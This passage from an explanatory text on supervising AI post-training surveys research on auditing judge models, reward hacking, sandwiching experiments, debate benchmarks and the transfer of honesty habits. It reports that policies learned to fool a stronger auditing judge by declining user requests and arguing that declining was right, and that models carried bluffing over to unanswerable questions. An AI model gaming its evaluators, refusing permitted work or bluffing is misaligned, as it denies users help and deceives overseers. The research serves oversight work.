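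Developers who have no answer key often audit the training judge with a stronger one. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has both judges mark the same responses and counts the criteria that only the training judge credits. It notes that the stronger judge is not ground truth.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, show how such an audit can fail. They treated GPT-OSS-120B as the source of truth and trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores. When the smaller judges scored responses without reasoning, the policies they trained eventually received low scores from GPT-OSS-120B, so the audit caught the problem. When the judges reasoned first, the policies scored very highly with GPT-OSS-120B as well, but they did so by declining the user's request and arguing that declining was right. One such policy, based on an 8B Llama model, beat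 Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons judged by GPT-4.1. A stronger judge still has no reference answer, and a policy can learn to fool it without training against it.

Two other checks don't require a trusted judge. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a judge a known bias so they can see when a policy starts to exploit it. Mahmoud and colleagues have the policy write responses with the rubric in view, then measure how likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. In all four of their main runs, this measure peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score. A developer can therefore use it to decide when to stop training, even if the judge's reward is still rising.

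Researchers can also use known answers to test whole methods of supervision. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed an experiment called "sandwiching", which uses a task where a model is more capable than one group of people but less capable than another. The less capable group tries to get reliable work from the model without the experts' help. The experts then evaluate the result. The non-experts are in the position everyone would be in with a model that surpassed all experts, except that here the experts can tell them whether they succeeded.

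Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simplified version. People answered 100 difficult exam questions, or 100 questions about a 5,000-word story they had five minutes to read. They could question an unreliable AI assistant but couldn't retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. With the assistant's help, people scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. Each result covers only four people. The researchers excluded a fifth person from each group because that person scored higher unaided than the model, which didn't fit the design.

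The experiment measured whether people reached the right answer, not what a model would learn from their verdicts. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that what the model would learn matters more. A judge who believes everything would look accurate with a model that usually tells the truth, but would give it no incentive to do so. The benchmark therefore compares a model's reward for arguing for the true answer with its reward for arguing for the false one. If the judge's final probability for the model's answer is 0.8 in the first case and 0.6 in the second, the advantage of honesty is ln 0.8 − ln 0.6, or about 0.29.

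In a small trial with 100 maths problems and a single model as judge, debate gave honesty the largest advantage. The judge did worse when it could question one adviser than when it received no arguments. The researchers warn that methods which do well in such tests may work only in subjects where the truth is available. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to a less tidy task, in which non-experts guide a model in working out software requirements.

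### From questions with answers to questions without

Sandwiching is useful only if a method that works where somebody knows the answers also works where nobody does. Ordinary training relies on a similar assumption, because models learn from maths and code problems with answer keys and then give advice that no key covers. The reward can't guarantee that habits learned on those problems carry over to advice, because a model that can distinguish the two could behave differently on each without losing any reward.

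*Where and What to Reward?* by Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) reports the most controlled test of general skill. They trained copies of a four-billion-parameter base model with the same method and number of prompts, but varied the prompts and the reward. Some copies had their answers graded against reference answers, while others were scored by a reward model that was not given one. The last two columns of the table give scores on two tests of open-ended conversation.

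| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths prompts, reference answers | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths prompts, reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat prompts, reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on maths with reference answers greatly improved conversation, but much less than training on chat did. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) cites other signs of such transfer, including DeepSeek-R1's strong creative writing after reinforcement learning mostly on reasoning tasks.

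In the other direction, chat training with no reference answers improved maths about as much as maths training did. So training with an evaluator that lacks the answers doesn't always make a model more persuasive instead of more skilled. This model could reason at length and started at 72% accuracy, so making wrong answers convincing would have raised its reward less. Its reward model was also trained on human preferences, not copied from the policy. Many of the gains may also come from a base model learning to use abilities it already had.

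The conversation scores come from a judge model without reference answers, so they measure what such a judge prefers. They don't show whether the models became more truthful or more open about their uncertainty.

Two other experiments bear more directly on honesty. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* showed that a model that had learned to always answer on solvable maths problems carried this habit over to unanswerable factual questions. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a model to state its confidence on maths problems and then tested it on SimpleQA's factual questions. Its calibration there was much better than the original model's and rivalled that of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, although it got very few answers right.

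The trained model could have achieved this by always stating low confidence, but it also did well on a measure that doesn't depend on its accuracy, so it seems to have learned more than that. RLCR's calibration also carried over to unfamiliar tasks, but only partly. Either bluffing or calibration can apparently spread from maths to factual questions, depending on which one the reward encouraged.

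Even these tests need a known correct response. SimpleQA has an answer key, though the researchers didn't use it in training. Unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, come closer to the real problem because nobody knows the answer. But the grader still has a correct response to check for, which is declining to answer. For a disputed medical decision or a plan that will take ten years to test, there may be no known correct response to check for.
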